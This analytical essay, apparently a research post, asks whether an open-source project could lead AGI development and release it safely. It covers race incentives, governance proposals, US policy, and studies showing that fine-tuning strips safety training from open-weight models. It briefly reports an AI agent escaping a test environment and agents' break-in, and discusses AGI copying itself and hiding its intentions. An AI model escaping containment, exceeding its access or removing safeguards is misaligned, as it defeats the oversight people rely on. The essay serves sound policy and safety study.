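*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety reasons in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. In October, Altman told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while it waited for everyone to coordinate, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relays an account in The Information.

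On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way for companies to be careful without falling behind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

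An open developer that ignored the limit would pass the companies once it had caught up. If it accepted the limit, it could gain a great deal, because the richer companies would have to stop there and the open project could catch up without hurrying. A shared limit would give the open team the time that the 2012 commenter hoped to get from patient customers.

Publishing the scores could backfire if the agreement failed. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know how skilled their rivals are, which scores on a common measure would show. But secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

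Even a company's entire current lead might not give it enough time for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years, and concludes that this probably requires an agreement with China. An open project three months behind the leader makes such an agreement more necessary and adds another developer that has to take part.

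A company worried about AI may keep developing it because it expects a worse outcome if somebody else does so instead. RogerDearnaley gives an illustration in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a company thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops AI quickly itself, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would raise the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%.

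This calculation depends on who would take over. If the next in line were an open project that the company trusted as much as itself, stopping would not add to the risk. A careful open contender could therefore make it easier for a company to stop, and OpenAI promised in its charter to do so for such a project. But the project would have to be ahead of all the less careful developers, and the company would have to trust everyone who could build on what the project published.

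Another commenter on the post, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic's delay was real, since a company that had just finished training some models might have planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. Amodei proposes letting independent evaluators work inside companies with roughly the same access as employees. An open project could publish its training logs as it went along, which would make a breach of an agreement harder to hide, though rivals would also learn from the logs.

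### Safety work in the open

The best safety argument for an open contender is that more people can examine its work. This isn't obviously a gain, because outsiders can make a system more capable as well as safer, but Bostrom suggests two reasons safety might benefit more. First, developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability, because a weak system soon fails at its tasks while an unsafe one may seem fine for a long time. Outsiders are less likely to share this wishful thinking. Second, outsiders may care more about safety, since everybody benefits from it, whereas the developer gets most of the reward for making the system more capable.

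Bostrom adds that this could have the opposite effect on an unusually careful group, because outsiders might weaken its concern for safety. That is a problem for the project the 2012 commenter had in mind, which anybody could influence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a better one replaces it. Another advantage of open models is that their published weights stay available, so researchers can keep studying a model after its developer has moved on, although what they learn may not apply to its successors.

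Most of these benefits don't require a developer to give its system away. Bostrom thinks that sharing safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he favours letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's goals. Evaluators inside a company can do some of this without shortening its lead. But there are fewer of them, and the company can choose whom to admit unless the law dictates otherwise, whereas researchers can study open weights without anyone's permission.

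A developer can also make others more careful by example. In *Part 2* of his essay, Amodei says Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies usually become much more interested in those practices. He admits that a leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

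Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own racing encourages others to race, and that its safety standards are still far too low. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes. An open project could do the same by showing that careful methods work and publishing them for everybody to use, without trying to reach AGI first.

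### Is the prize worth racing for?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in anyone's interest, even the likely winner's. They write mainly about countries and begin with the usual case for racing. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

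They then argue that this understates the dangers. A race leaves less time for safety research and for slow social processes such as passing laws. It also makes nuclear war more likely, for example because a country that expects to fall hopelessly behind may attack first. They therefore reduce the payoff from 2 points to 1 when both countries race.

That change gives the countries a stronger reason to make an agreement, but not to hold back alone. If the other country holds back, a country still gets 4 points by racing instead of 3, and if the other races, it gets 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a country should do if it is certain its opponent will race. They think such certainty is implausible, and that a country can influence its opponent through cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

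They also question whether the winner could dominate other countries, since a slightly better AI may not be enough. A country might need something like the thirtieth generation of AI while its rivals were still on the fifteenth, and rivals can prevent such a gap through copying, theft or sabotage.

An open contender might make the race calmer. If everybody can download a system only three months behind the best one, no country is likely to get fifteen generations ahead, so there is less reason to race for domination. Even without winning, an open project that stayed close behind the leader could therefore make first place less valuable, including to governments that want military power.

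A short lead could still be decisive if AI speeds up research so much that three months bring as much progress as several years do today. Governments and companies also act on what they believe, true or not. Amodei said one reason not to stop was the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, even though Chinese open models were already close behind.

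## If an open project won, would it be safe to release the system?

Before publishing the weights, an open project that reached AGI first would have to judge whether the system was safe enough to release. A closed developer makes a similar judgement whenever it launches a product, but it can withdraw the product afterwards.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Companies that sell access to a model run it on computers they control. If customers find a dangerous fault, the company can correct it for everybody, cut off the people who exploit it, or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes the weights, people copy them to their own machines, and the developer can't correct those copies or switch them off. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the fault can keep using the old one.

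Ordinary open-source software has a milder form of this problem. A security hole in a program mostly endangers the people who run it, so they have good reason to install the fix. But if a model helps criminals, it mostly endangers other people, and the criminals don't want it fixed.

Supporters and critics of open weights both see risks in releasing them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei thinks open models become harder to control as they improve. In the July 2026 letter that Microsoft hosts, companies defending open weights accept that these carry "real and distinct risks". According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories also accept that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

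Because release is permanent, a project may have reason to wait even when it expects releasing to do more good than harm. Suppose that publishing the AGI gains 10 points if it is safe and loses 100 if it isn't, and that the developers think there is a 5% chance it is unsafe. Publishing at once is worth 4.5 points on average. If another month of testing would lose 1 point through delay but catch an unsafe system four times out of five, waiting is worth 7.5. But if a careless rival is so close behind that the delay would lose more than 4 points, the project does better to publish immediately.

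### Safeguards that users can remove

Some safeguards are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. These run on the company's computers, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can weaken this safeguard with further training.

AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), an essay against releasing AGI, points out that users made "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models shortly after each release. Doing this to Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees. The essay concludes that any AGI built like today's models would eventually lose its safeguards once it was widely available.

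Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards last, but have mostly tested them differently, so the results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters through the same tests. Five of them were versions of one Llama model with added defences. The study tried nine kinds of tampering on each model and searched for the most damaging settings, as a determined attacker would. It scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). It counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that has lost most of its knowledge is little use to a criminal.

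Every model failed to resist tampering. The most effective tampering raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 in all 21 cases, and to between 0.86 and 0.90 for the larger models without added defences. One of the five defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had already cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Even training on harmless material weakened safeguards, so a business that adapts an open model to its own work may weaken them by accident.

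Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood full-strength tampering. Against a much weaker attack, one defence cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. That might stop a casual user, but an attacker who can manage the weak attack can usually manage a stronger one. All these models are tiny compared with a frontier model, but tampering worked about as well in a few trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, so there is no sign that larger models are harder to change.

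### Models that never learned the dangerous part

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers building an open GPT-3, collaborated on the work with the UK's AI Security Institute.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. One version discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents. Another used a small AI model to check flagged documents in the last part of the training data and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

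The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the subject removed from their training data, but about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing subject, the filtering held up for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

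This is the most encouraging result so far, but the amount of retraining was still small. The models had first been trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the retraining used, and each attempt to retrain them took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble finding good text than finding computing power. The fairly harmless research dataset they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

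Filtering has a more basic weakness for an AGI, which could learn the missing material if it was in a library or on the internet, just as skilled humans can learn subjects they have never studied. The filtered models could already use a passage containing the answer to a question when they were given one. A second defence, which disrupts a model's processing of the forbidden subject, made this harder, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage.

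Filtering also seems to work against dangerous knowledge but not against harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models whose makers had removed toxic text from the training data were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes. Some knowledge is also too useful to leave out. For example, a system has to recognise a security hole to repair it, and the same ability lets it break into a computer.

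An open project that published an AGI with today's methods would therefore have to assume that some people would soon run it without safeguards. Whether it should publish anyway depends on how much harm those people could do and how well everyone else could respond. LessWrong users were arguing about this long before such models existed to test.

### Stolen code and exploding laptops

The 2012 commenter who proposed the open-source project expected readers to object that bad people would write their own versions of a free AGI. The commenter replied that they would get one anyway, because pirates crack commercial software within days, companies spy on one another, and somebody might steal a closed AGI's code "THE VERY NEXT DAY". In that case, the commenter argued, the best protection against dangerous AGIs would be for every open-source programmer to have a friendly one they could edit.

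Another participant replied by imagining a program, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, that could make any laptop explode with the force of a nuclear bomb. The participant would not be happy to give everyone a copy, even though thieves might take it anyway. An AGI could likewise be cheap to turn into a weapon and much less useful for defence than for attack.

The commenter doubted that an AGI would fit on a floppy disk but agreed that it would be extremely powerful, and argued that everyone should have it for that reason. Because power corrupts, the commenter thought nobody should have that much of it alone. Citizens would need AGI to keep their governments in check, branches of government would need it against each other, and honest people would need it against criminals. The commenter compared this to mutually assured destruction, in which neither of two enemies attacks because the other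 could destroy it in return, and wanted the right to bear arms to include AGI. Even if every AGI started out friendly, people would hack or trick some of them, so the commenter thought others would need their own. The commenter ended by asking what else could stop AGI from corrupting the people who controlled it.

The commenter was right about the floppy disk. At half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, or nearly a million floppy disks. A thief would also need expensive computers to run it. So a stolen model is harder to move and use than the pirated software the commenter had in mind, though neither difficulty would stop a government.

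Theft has also been less common than the commenter expected. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers, and a customer's employee leaked a Mistral model the following year. In both cases the developer had already given outsiders the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have sold access to their leading models for years, and as far as the public knows, nobody has posted stolen weights from any of those models online.

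Even a successful theft would probably spread an AGI less widely than a release. A spy agency that stole the system would probably keep it to itself, because publishing it would help the agency's enemies. The AGI would then have two owners instead of millions. That could be terrible if the second owner was a dictatorship, but everyone else wouldn't necessarily need the weights. The original developer would still have its copy and could let defenders use it through a paid service. Defenders would need the weights only if the developer refused to serve them or if its safeguards blocked legitimate security work.

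Mutually assured destruction is also a doubtful way to deter millions of people. During the Cold War, it involved a few governments that had a lot to lose and could usually tell who had launched a missile. Someone who attacks with an AGI may be impossible to identify, and some attackers don't care whether they survive. In the exploding laptop example, owning one doesn't protect anyone from a neighbour's.

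Hacking fits the commenter's argument better. Defenders can use an AI to find the same security holes as attackers, and one patch protects everyone who installs it. The signatories of the 2026 letter rely on this when they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. AI Frontiers replies that the United States and its allies already have excellent virologists and physicists, so an AGI that gives everyone that expertise would help their enemies more. That seems right for weapons, where there may be no equivalent of a patch.

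### Open source as an equaliser

In an earlier exchange on the same forum, probably from late 2010, a critic called open-source AGI "disastrously bad" because people who can read the source code can also run it. If a team shares the code of an almost finished AGI, it no longer controls the decision about whether the system is safe enough to run. Many groups decide for themselves, perhaps after changing the system's goals, and the hastiest group runs it first.

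The danger grows quickly with the number of groups. If each of 100 groups independently has a 1% chance of starting the AGI too early, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A defender of open source answered that sharing the code makes it less likely that anyone will get far ahead. There would be a race whether or not people shared code, and the worst outcome was for a disreputable organisation to gain a lead and keep it for a long time. The critic replied that sharing would protect against this only under four conditions, and estimated how likely each was:

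1. No AGI ever goes "foom", forum slang for improving itself so fast that it leaves all the others behind (0.4).
2. Everybody has to share their code, so that no bad organisation can take the open version, add secret improvements and gain an advantage (0.2).
3. Competing AIs keep one another's power in balance at every stage of their development (0.05).
4. Nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable (0.5).

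The last condition concerns what developers can gain by being careless. A careful developer wants an AI to keep its intended goals as it learns and changes. If an AI can become more powerful when it doesn't have to keep those goals, careless developers will have the stronger AIs.

If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500. They probably aren't independent, because AIs are more likely to stay in balance if none of them suddenly gets far ahead. But the combined chance can't be higher than the chance of the least likely condition, so on the critic's figures it is at most 5%.

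The defender disagreed with most of this and fully expected some organisations to keep their code secret, asking how the probability of that could be "as low as 0.8". But if secrecy is nearly certain, the second condition almost certainly fails, and the critic's result gets even smaller. The defender's position makes sense only if openness can do some good without meeting all four conditions.

That seems to be what the defender meant. The defender claimed that open source makes a fairly even balance of power more likely than secrecy does. The critic's estimate doesn't test this claim because it includes no figure for secrecy. If a world of secret projects had a one in 1,000 chance of turning out well, one in 500 would be an improvement. The defender's evidence came from the software industry, where companies with secret code appeared to be responsible for many of the worst abuses.

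The defender also relied on the right to fork, which means copying a project's code and developing it separately. If the people in charge of an open project behave unethically, others can start an ethical version, whereas users of a closed program have to accept what its owner gives them. For example, when the developers of OpenOffice, a free office suite, feared that their new owner, Oracle, would exploit users, they took the code and started LibreOffice.

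The critic thought this reversed cause and effect, because organisations that want to abuse their users don't publish their code. The critic added that a fork gives people good software without stopping others from running bad software. The defender answered that good software is a kind of defence, since people with a capable AI can build protection and anticipate attacks, while people who can't run one are "probably pretty screwed".

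The defender was right that secrecy would persist. In 2026, closed developers use published research but keep many of their own improvements secret, which the second condition was meant to rule out. Forking has also become less equal than it was for LibreOffice. Almost anyone can adapt a published model, including to remove its safeguards, but only a group with very many chips can develop it into a much better one.

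### What changed Scott Alexander's mind

This difference in computing power persuaded Alexander, a well-known critic of openness, to soften his position. In a 2015 essay, he warned that publishing research would help the careless Dr. Amoral overtake the careful Dr. Good. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he explains that he and other early critics had pictured AI as algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who obtained them could become a leading developer. He finds the current situation less frightening because people who download a model "can use it but not improve upon it".

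He is now neutral about open weights, although he doubts they can last. He estimates that closed developers are about six months ahead. If they learn to control their systems while open systems remain dangerous, they will have six months to warn everyone and prepare, and they will still have the stronger AIs afterwards.

Alexander worries more about human misuse but expects it to begin with small disasters. Governments hate paying to prevent a disaster but tend to overreact after one, so if criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, he expects a ban long before the internet collapses. Similarly, he argues that AI would double the effectiveness of biological attacks before multiplying it by a thousand, and doubling it might only raise the deaths in a typical attack from one to two. He thinks that would be enough to make a government act, so campaigners shouldn't waste their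 influence demanding a ban before then.

Alexander admits such attacks are so rare that there might not be one in time. Going from a twofold to a thousandfold increase takes about nine more doublings. If AI managed one doubling a month, and attempts happened at random about once a year, the chance of no attempt in those nine months would be about 47%. He thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would be enough to alarm people.

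His argument is reasonable for open models that follow closed ones, but most of it fails if an open project wins. There would then be no closed developer with a six-month lead and a stronger AI. Small disasters would also give much shorter warning if the open system were far more capable than anything before it. A ban could prevent the next release, but people would already have the AGI.

Alexander's rule is that people should demand action in advance only if waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets this test, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. A published AGI that somebody could develop into such a system might meet it too. Improving the AGI would take more computing power than hobbyists have, but governments and large companies have enough and could start from the published weights.

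The prospect of a ban could also weaken the incentive argument. If investors expect governments to outlaw free AGI after the first serious incident, they can expect paying customers to return, at least the law-abiding businesses. A free AGI that looks dangerous might therefore discourage rivals less than a safe one.

### The danger of keeping it closed

AI Frontiers goes much further than Alexander. Its essay compares a released AGI to an invasive species such as the cane toad, which is very hard to remove once established. An AGI could earn money, rent computers, copy itself and improve its own design, and without safeguards it might do all this for purposes nobody intended. The essay doesn't establish that this would happen. Today's models depend on large, expensive computers that their owners can turn off, and the argument rests partly on the assumption that an AGI would want to improve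 itself because this helps with almost any goal. But nobody could inspect or correct every copy of a released AGI, and a single copy that behaved this way would be enough to start the spread.

The essay doesn't recommend leaving AGI to closed companies either. It predicts that if a developer doesn't publish its AGI, the system will be stolen or leaked, or will copy itself out. The 2012 commenter expected this too and therefore wanted to give everyone a copy. The essay instead concludes that nobody should build an AGI until they can definitely control it.

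If companies build one anyway and keep it closed, a few of them could end up controlling a technology that everybody else needs. They could raise prices, cut off critics or decide what the system may discuss, and a government could pressure them to do so. The industry letter warns that a few closed models could be single points of failure. Alexander compares owning an AI to being a yeoman, who farmed his own land, and renting one to being a serf. He thinks there are ways to stay free without open weights, but that they are fewer and harder.

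The OpenAI agents' break-in of July 2026 is relevant to both dangers. Axios calls it a live test of Amodei's argument that open models are hard to control, but the models belonged to a closed developer, so the incident supports Nvidia's reply that such risks "are not unique to open systems". Still, OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, which no developer could have done with copies running on strangers' computers.

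Publishing the weights would spread power less evenly than the 2012 commenter hoped. If each copy of the AGI needed sixteen H100 chips, OpenAI, with computers equal to about 1.7 million H100s, could run more than 100,000 copies, while a small business with sixteen chips could run one. Citizens would benefit from no longer depending on one supplier's permission, but with far less computing power than their government, they could hardly hope to match it in a conflict, even with the same AGI.

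### What American policy allowed in 2026

The American debate about restricting open weights in 2026 was largely about Chinese models. An open-weights letter from Nvidia and 24 other companies appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, sees the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from limiting open weights on safety grounds.

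The government was also preparing to test the most capable American models. An executive order in early June called for a voluntary framework under which developers could let officials check a model for cybersecurity risks before its release. Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, and it did not clearly define either criterion. The framework also said that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

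Leaving open models out of the government's review gave their developers a small advantage. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some people expected this to help companies that were trying to catch up. If a closed developer postpones a launch by 30 days for the review and an open one doesn't, the open developer's lag shrinks by 30 days even though its model is no better.

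A voluntary American framework could do little about Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists other measures that officials had considered, such as making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, or requiring a licence to do business with the developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

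The exemption for open models was in doubt almost immediately. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported it on 5 August. The same day, *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies they might extend the framework to open weights. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a Wired report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The government had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check whether it now included open models.

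An open AGI would certainly count as a frontier model, but the review is voluntary, so the project could decline it and publish anyway. If it wanted a review, it might have trouble meeting the conditions. During the 30 days, a developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. A project that had shared its weights with volunteers throughout development could no longer do that.

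## What arrangements have been proposed to let an open project win safely?

People have proposed several arrangements that would let an open project avoid both publishing an untested AGI and leaving the market to closed companies. These arrangements differ a great deal in how they would affect a company deciding whether to build a rival.

The company in the earlier example must spend $3 billion and needs an advantage worth $7.50 a month to each of its 100 million users during a four-month lead. With an advantage of only $5, it stays out. If a safety measure then makes the free AGI worth $3 a month less to its users, the company's advantage rises to $8. It can now earn $3.2 billion, so it enters.

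### Steering the AGI itself

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, hoped to make an openly developed AGI safer through its design and education. They proposed that developers should:

1. build an AGI that can learn ethics in all the ways people do, including from past cases, reasoned rules, habit and empathy;
2. teach it in stages, so that it learns to share before it hears about abstract justice;
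3. give it a few stable top-level goals and let it derive its other goals from them;
4. keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved;
5. connect it to the internet, where many people can teach it and it can find out what they value;
6. create online tools that help people who disagree to work out values they can all accept;
7. build a community of AGIs with similar ethics, which can correct a member that goes wrong;
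8. develop the theory of AGI ethics alongside the software, and revise both as they learn more;
9. start soon, while slow computers still keep progress gradual.

In the third proposal, Goertzel and Pitt avoid copying human motivation into something much more capable than people, because people drop their goals, pursue conflicting ones and often abuse power. The sixth borrows from talks that helped end apartheid in South Africa, in which opponents explored possible futures together in detail. Goertzel and Pitt admit that, under the seventh, if one AGI suddenly improves far beyond the others, the rest may be unable to stop it.

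On his website, Goertzel recommends the paper as a discussion of why open source helps to make AGIs treat humans well, but the paper offers this only as an intuition. Goertzel and Pitt distrust self-appointed elites deciding for everyone, and they point out that a secret group can be taken over or lose members to a rival. They also note that terrorists make little use of dangerous technology that anyone can read about, apparently because few of them have the skills to turn it into a working system. This is less reassuring for a published AGI, because the AGI could supply those skills.

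Nobody has tested the nine proposals on an AGI. In 2012, OpenCog's game characters had goals such as keeping up their energy, understanding their surroundings and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt say they did not choose these goals to promote friendliness. Closed developers have tried something like the fifth and sixth proposals. In 2023, for example, Anthropic trained a small model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had suggested and voted on. The ninth proposal is out of date. Goertzel and Pitt thought AGI research was too slow to outpace work on ethics, but in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training a model partly to give its alignment work more time.

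The company's customers would get a complete AGI free, so most of the incentive argument still holds. The fourth proposal causes the most trouble because an AGI that consults people before it changes itself will improve more slowly than it could, as Goertzel and Pitt accept. A company could copy the code, remove the consultation and sell the faster-improving version. If starting from the free code cut its costs to $1 billion, it would need an advantage worth only $2.50 a month.

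Goertzel and Pitt also discuss an "AGI Nanny", a system with the power to watch and police the world. It would forcibly prevent anyone, including a company that expected large profits, from building a more advanced AGI until people understood how to do so safely. Goertzel and Pitt see no reason in principle why this couldn't work, but they don't know how such a system could come to power ethically. They also say that a less patient team might take the same open code and try to build something more powerful first.

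### Publishing the safety work

A project could publish what it learns about safety and keep the AGI's code and weights secret. In his 2017 paper, Bostrom also favours openness about a project's values, goals and governance, because this helps projects whose aims appeal to many people. He suggests that developers own shares in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate, so that competitors have a stake in each other's success. He is less sure about publishing how capable a system is. That would help society prepare, but it could intensify the race and would show a government when to take over the project.

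*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a later online essay, applies the idea to governments. If the United States discovered a better way to detect when an AI is being deceptive and kept it secret, its adversaries would go on using less safe methods, and one of them might lose control of an AI, which would endanger Americans too. Publishing the method would make everybody safer, and the United States would keep its lead because the method doesn't help anyone train a bigger model. The essay proposes that states publish the code, training procedures and tests, disclose failures, and accept inspections like those for nuclear material. It argues that legislatures would have to compel security agencies, which are unlikely to do this voluntarily.

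The essay claims that publishing has no strategic downside, which is too strong. It concedes that training a model on human ratings makes it both safer and more useful, and it proposes removing the details that help capabilities where possible and otherwise accepting a small loss. This overlap also matters commercially, because businesses will pay more for an AI agent that reliably does what they ask, so a published method for this improves every competitor's product. Published tests also become less informative once developers train on them.

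Companies already publish some of their safety research, and the UK's AI Security Institute gives away its software for testing models. As far as the public knows, no government has published the alignment methods of a secret AI programme.

Under this arrangement, the company gains knowledge but its customers get no free substitute. If safety work would have accounted for $300 million of the $3 billion, and the company can now copy all of it, building the rival costs $2.7 billion. The company then has slightly more reason to enter the race, but is also more likely to build something safe.

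### Testing first and opening in stages

A project that intends to publish everything can do so gradually. It could test the AGI privately, bring in outside evaluators, and then let the public use it on the project's own computers. It would publish the weights only after months of ordinary use had revealed no serious danger. The 2012 commenter wanted the open team to finish its tests before release, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

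In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) now calls the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights misplaced. But he says it led OpenAI to discover "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing gradually more capable systems so that society can adapt to each one. OpenAI mostly applies this to paid access. An open project would have to go further and release the weights, and GPT-2 is weak evidence that this can be done safely, because the model turned out to be fairly harmless.

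Testing also gives rivals time to launch first. Until a free AGI exists, the company in the example can charge $100 a month, so 100 million users would repay its $3 billion in nine days. If the open project tests for six months, any company that can launch during that time has a strong reason to hurry.

The project could reduce this problem by selling access at cost as soon as the most important tests were complete. In the earlier example, running the AGI costs $15 a month per user. If the open project charged that price, a rival could charge little more than the value of its advantage, and the open project could still correct faults and cut off criminals. This seems the best compromise for the testing period, but serving 100 million users would take a great many computers and cost $1.5 billion a month.

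The project might also never take the last step. Once people were paying $15 for something worth $100, the project's backers would see how much they could earn by raising the price. Meta's record is discouraging too, since it opened a large Muse Spark model only after it had better ones.

### A publicly funded international laboratory

In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, petitioned governments to set up a laboratory like CERN to build open AI models. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. LAION asked for at least 100,000 advanced chips. Even if these were all H100s, they would have only about 6% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

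*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) compares several such plans. A "CERN for AGI" might be fairer than a project belonging to one country, and more acceptable to the great powers. But it would need enormous public funding, and treaties take a long time to negotiate. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is more than thirty times what CERN spends in a year, which is roughly $1.5 billion. When Bostrom wrote, no international organisation ran a frontier AGI project, and no national government was known to run one.

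He also worries that the laboratory would struggle to prevent theft by spies before its system was safe to use, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. A laboratory that planned to publish its AGI would have less to lose from theft than a secret one, but a thief could still run the untested version.

If the laboratory publishes a working AGI, customers have a free substitute and the company needs its $7.50 advantage. If the laboratory publishes only scientific papers, as physicists do, the company gets free research and keeps its customers. The laboratory might also raise the company's costs, because Bostrom expects a truly massive project to absorb a significant share of the world's computing power and talent. If those costs rose to $5 billion, the company would need an advantage of $12.50.

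Bostrom doubts that any laboratory feasible today would be large enough to gain a commanding lead. He points out that companies and powerful countries could still run their own projects unless governments agreed to abandon theirs and ban private ones, and he sees little political will for this.

Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that a ban on AGI research would fail. Until an impressive demonstration convinced everyone that AGI was close, they thought, nobody could define AGI research clearly enough to prohibit it without also banning useful AI. After such a demonstration, some countries would continue the research and profit from it while others negotiated. Lawmakers have since found a rough criterion in training compute. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold like this makes a ban easier to write,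 but it doesn't make countries more likely to agree to one.

### Promising to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be settled case by case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

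An open project could qualify, though the promise doesn't require openness. A project that qualified would lose a competitor and gain that competitor's staff and computers, more than any of the other arrangements offers. But the charter doesn't specify who decides whether a project is close enough or careful enough. Goertzel, for example, thinks AGI may be close, but OpenAI probably hasn't considered stepping aside for him.

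It is no longer clear whether the promise to step aside stands. In April 2026 Altman published five new principles for OpenAI, and Euronews (2026) noted that they did not mention it. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) said that these principles guide its work. The charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise that month, and OpenAI did not withdraw it in either of the newer documents. The closest statement in the new principles is that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. In November, OpenAI defended competition as a source of progress and choice and a protection against concentrated power.

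OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that the directors asked Dario Amodei about combining the two companies. The companies did not merge, and Altman returned within days. A merger would in any case have joined two closed developers during a crisis over OpenAI's leadership.

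A promise to step aside doesn't change the company's incentives. If its advantage is worth $20 a month, it expects $8 billion in sales and would give up $5 billion in profit by keeping the promise. Its investors may object, and Bostrom says such commitments could complicate a stock-market listing. Every leading company would also have to make the promise, because any that didn't could take over the market the others left.

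### Opening the ownership

Bostrom tentatively favours a plan called open global investment. Companies would keep their AGI closed, but people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

His fullest example is a single American company with three kinds of shares, carrying 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the others might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The company might cap any one country's holdings at perhaps 20%. It could also give foreign governments digital keys to its data centres, so that the computers would stop if enough of those governments objected to how the United States was treating the company.

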